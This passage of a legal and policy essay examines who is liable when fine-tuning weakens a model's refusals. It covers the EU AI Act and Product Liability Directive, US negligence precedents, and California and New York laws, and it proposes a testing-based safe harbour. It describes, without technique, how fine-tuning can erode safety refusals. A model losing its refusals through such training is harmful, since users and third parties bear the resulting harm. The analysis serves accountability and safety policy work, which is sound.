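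Once the rule applies, the original provider will have to tell a new provider about the system's "known limitations and failure modes", hand over technical documentation and give access for testing. Authorities will be able to fine providers that don't. This comes closer than any other rule in the Act to a duty to warn modifiers that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. But an original provider can avoid the rule by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

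High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. This spares companies from re-certifying old products, but it could discourage repairs. A company that finds that an exempt system has become less likely to refuse harmful requests might not fix it, for fear that retraining would count as a significant change.

The omnibus also weakened a duty that does cover the shop, and that was the Act's nearest equivalent to compulsory safety training in a laboratory. Companies that provide or deploy AI systems previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level.

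Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited companies from supplying AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company that carelessly modifies a model can break this rule without intending the system to produce such material. It is enough that such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification", and that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union gives refusal training and output filters as examples of safeguards.

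A company might stop an image generator from producing nudity and later train it on pictures of classical sculpture. If that training undoes the protection and the company sells the system without checking it, the company could break the prohibition through carelessness alone. A company that uses such a system but doesn't sell it breaks the prohibition only if it uses the system for the purpose of making prohibited images. Accidental output is exempt.

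Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights but takes little computation, so it is unclear whether it counts as a significant technical modification. If it does not, the original developer may have to show that its safeguards survive foreseeable training by customers.

### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers ordinary products as well as high-risk ones. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Liability is strict, so a victim must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, even when a company supplies it over the internet.

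Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification counts as substantial only if it increases the risk or creates a new hazard, and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.

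A rise in harmful compliance from 0.7% to 34% clearly increases the risk. It is harder to say whether Meta foresaw the change, since it publishes weights for others to fine-tune and researchers have warned since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. If Meta's risk assessment covered such training, the shop's modification might not be substantial. The shop could still be liable as the manufacturer of its own chatbot.

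Meta would have a good defence. A manufacturer is not liable for a defect that probably did not exist when it released the product, unless the cause remained within its control. Meta does not control downloaded copies. A company that fine-tunes a customer's model on its own servers would find this defence harder to use.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model as a hobby is therefore not liable under it, but a company that builds the model into a product is. It is less certain how courts will treat a large company that gives away model weights partly to promote its business.

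The injured customer could claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm or damaged property, but the directive does not cover purely financial loss, such as money lost to a fraudster. The shop might also argue that the chatbot's advice was not a software defect but information, which the directive does not treat as a product. Courts have not yet decided how that distinction applies to chatbots. If the customer establishes a defect, the shop cannot reduce what it owes because a malicious user also contributed to the harm.

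A victim who wants to sue for negligence instead must rely on national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier to prove when they involve AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

In the United States, the customer would mainly rely on state tort law. To win a negligence claim, they would have to show that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused the injury as a result.

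The furniture shop is the most obvious defendant. Research has made it foreseeable that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and testing for this costs little compared with a serious injury, so the customer has the stronger case under Hand's formula. A court might expect a furniture shop to know less about AI research than a software company does, which would strengthen the case against any consultant who fine-tuned the model for the shop. A company that deploys a model modified by strangers could also be negligent for failing to test it, even though the company did not cause the weakness.

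Two New York cases about machine guards suggest how a court might treat the original developer. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the employer had substantially altered a safe product. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a meat grinder injured a teenager after his employer had removed its guard. The same court held that a manufacturer may still be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable modification. The jury had assigned the employer 95% of the two companies' share of the blame and the manufacturer 5%.

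By this reasoning, Meta would probably not be liable for releasing a model that the shop later weakened, but it might be liable for not warning of the danger. The argument for a warning is stronger than in the grinder case, because an employer who removes a guard can see that it is gone, whereas the shop doesn't know that its model has stopped refusing. Developers also know of the danger, as Tse and colleagues' framework for Z.AI shows.

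Strict product liability is less certain for AI models because US courts disagree about whether software is a product. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed as far as they concerned the design of its app. As in Europe, someone who has lost only money will usually struggle to recover it through product liability.

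Orrick outlines ways for model providers and their licensees to divide these risks by contract. A contract might oblige the shop to re-test the model and reimburse Meta for any claims, but it cannot take away the rights of an injured customer who never signed it. Licence terms are also difficult to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited this.

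### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier developers", meaning those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the computation used to train Llama-3.1-8B. That total includes any later fine-tuning by the same developer. The law's fullest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because it has not used that much computation itself. Frontier developers must publish a new transparency report when they release a substantially modified version of one of their own models.

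New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she and the legislature had agreed to amend it to follow California's law and focus on large developers of the most capable models, so it does not cover the furniture shop either.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, specified who would be responsible for modified models. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations, would have taken over the developer's duties. For fine-tuning below either threshold, the original developer's duty to take reasonable care would have extended to versions that other people had fine-tuned.

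Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would change who is liable for harm caused by AI. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for AI and treat a deployer who substantially modifies a system as its developer. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI errors in the work of professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers publish enough about their models. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

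### The duties of honest laboratories

Duties under US select-agent law depend on which pathogens and toxins a laboratory holds, not on how much work went into changing them or whether anyone means harm. A registered laboratory must appoint an official responsible for compliance, write a biosafety plan, train its staff and keep records for three years. The government can fine an organisation up to $500,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, even if nobody falls ill.

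AI regulators could not easily copy the registration system. The government can list dangerous pathogens by name, but there is no comparable list of dangerous fine-tuned models, and a developer often cannot tell that a model is dangerous until after testing it. Requiring everyone who fine-tunes a model to register would cover an enormous number of harmless projects.

The rule for hospital laboratories that unexpectedly find a select agent is a more useful precedent. They must report it and normally have seven days to transfer or destroy the sample. An equivalent rule for AI might require a developer who finds that a deployed model has largely stopped refusing harmful requests to file a short report and to repair or withdraw the model within seven days.

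A reporting duty that began only with a bad test result could backfire, because developers could avoid it by not testing. A hospital has to identify the bacteria to treat the patient, but a furniture shop can operate for years without measuring how often its chatbot refuses requests. The reporting duty would have to come with a duty to test.

### Strict liability, negligence or a safe harbour

Strict liability would let victims recover damages without reconstructing a training run or proving what a reasonable developer would have done. It would also give developers a reason to look for faults that no standard test covers, such as refusals that fail only in Swahili. Under negligence, a developer who has done everything reasonable has no further financial reason to look.

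Strict liability can discourage people from giving models away. Suppose that a carefully tested and repaired model still causes an average of $500 of harm a year. Its developer would pay nothing under negligence but an average of $500 a year under strict liability. A shop that earns $5,000 a year from its chatbot would keep it running under either rule. But under strict liability, a student who earns nothing from a free model has good reason to withdraw it, even if other people gain far more than $500 from using it. The European exemption for non-commercial open-source software avoids this result by placing liability on the company that brings the model into its business.

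A negligence standard is less harsh on open-source developers who take care, but they may not know how much care is enough until a court decides. This is even harder to know when the duty extends to other people's modifications. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that broad "reasonable care" rules such as the one in SB 1047 burden open-weight developers disproportionately, because they cannot see or control what happens after release. He adds that preventing modification is technically infeasible once the weights are public.

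This is a strong objection to making Meta pay for every weakened copy of Llama. It is a much weaker objection to requiring Meta to test how ordinary fine-tuning affects the model and publish the result, since Meta can do both before release. It also does not excuse the shop, which controls its own copy.

A safe harbour protects developers from liability if they follow a defined practice. De Gregorio proposes one for developers who meet good standards of safety evaluation, transparency and responsible release. For modifiers, the conditions could be to test the original and modified models on the same harmful requests, repair any serious loss of refusals before deployment, and keep the results, all of which a student could do in an afternoon. Developers who publish a model for research could disclose the loss instead of repairing it.

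The protection would also ease developers' fear that a bad test result will count against them, because only developers who never test would be left unprotected.

But full immunity would leave some victims with nothing, and developers might tune their models to pass the required test while ignoring other dangers. A better compromise would be for courts to presume that a developer whose model passed the test had taken reasonable care, unless a victim could show that the developer knew of a danger the test had missed. This rule suits a furniture shop, whose most likely failure is to skip one cheap test, better than it suits a leading AI company, because nobody has yet written tests for some of the kinds of failure that will be among the company's worst.
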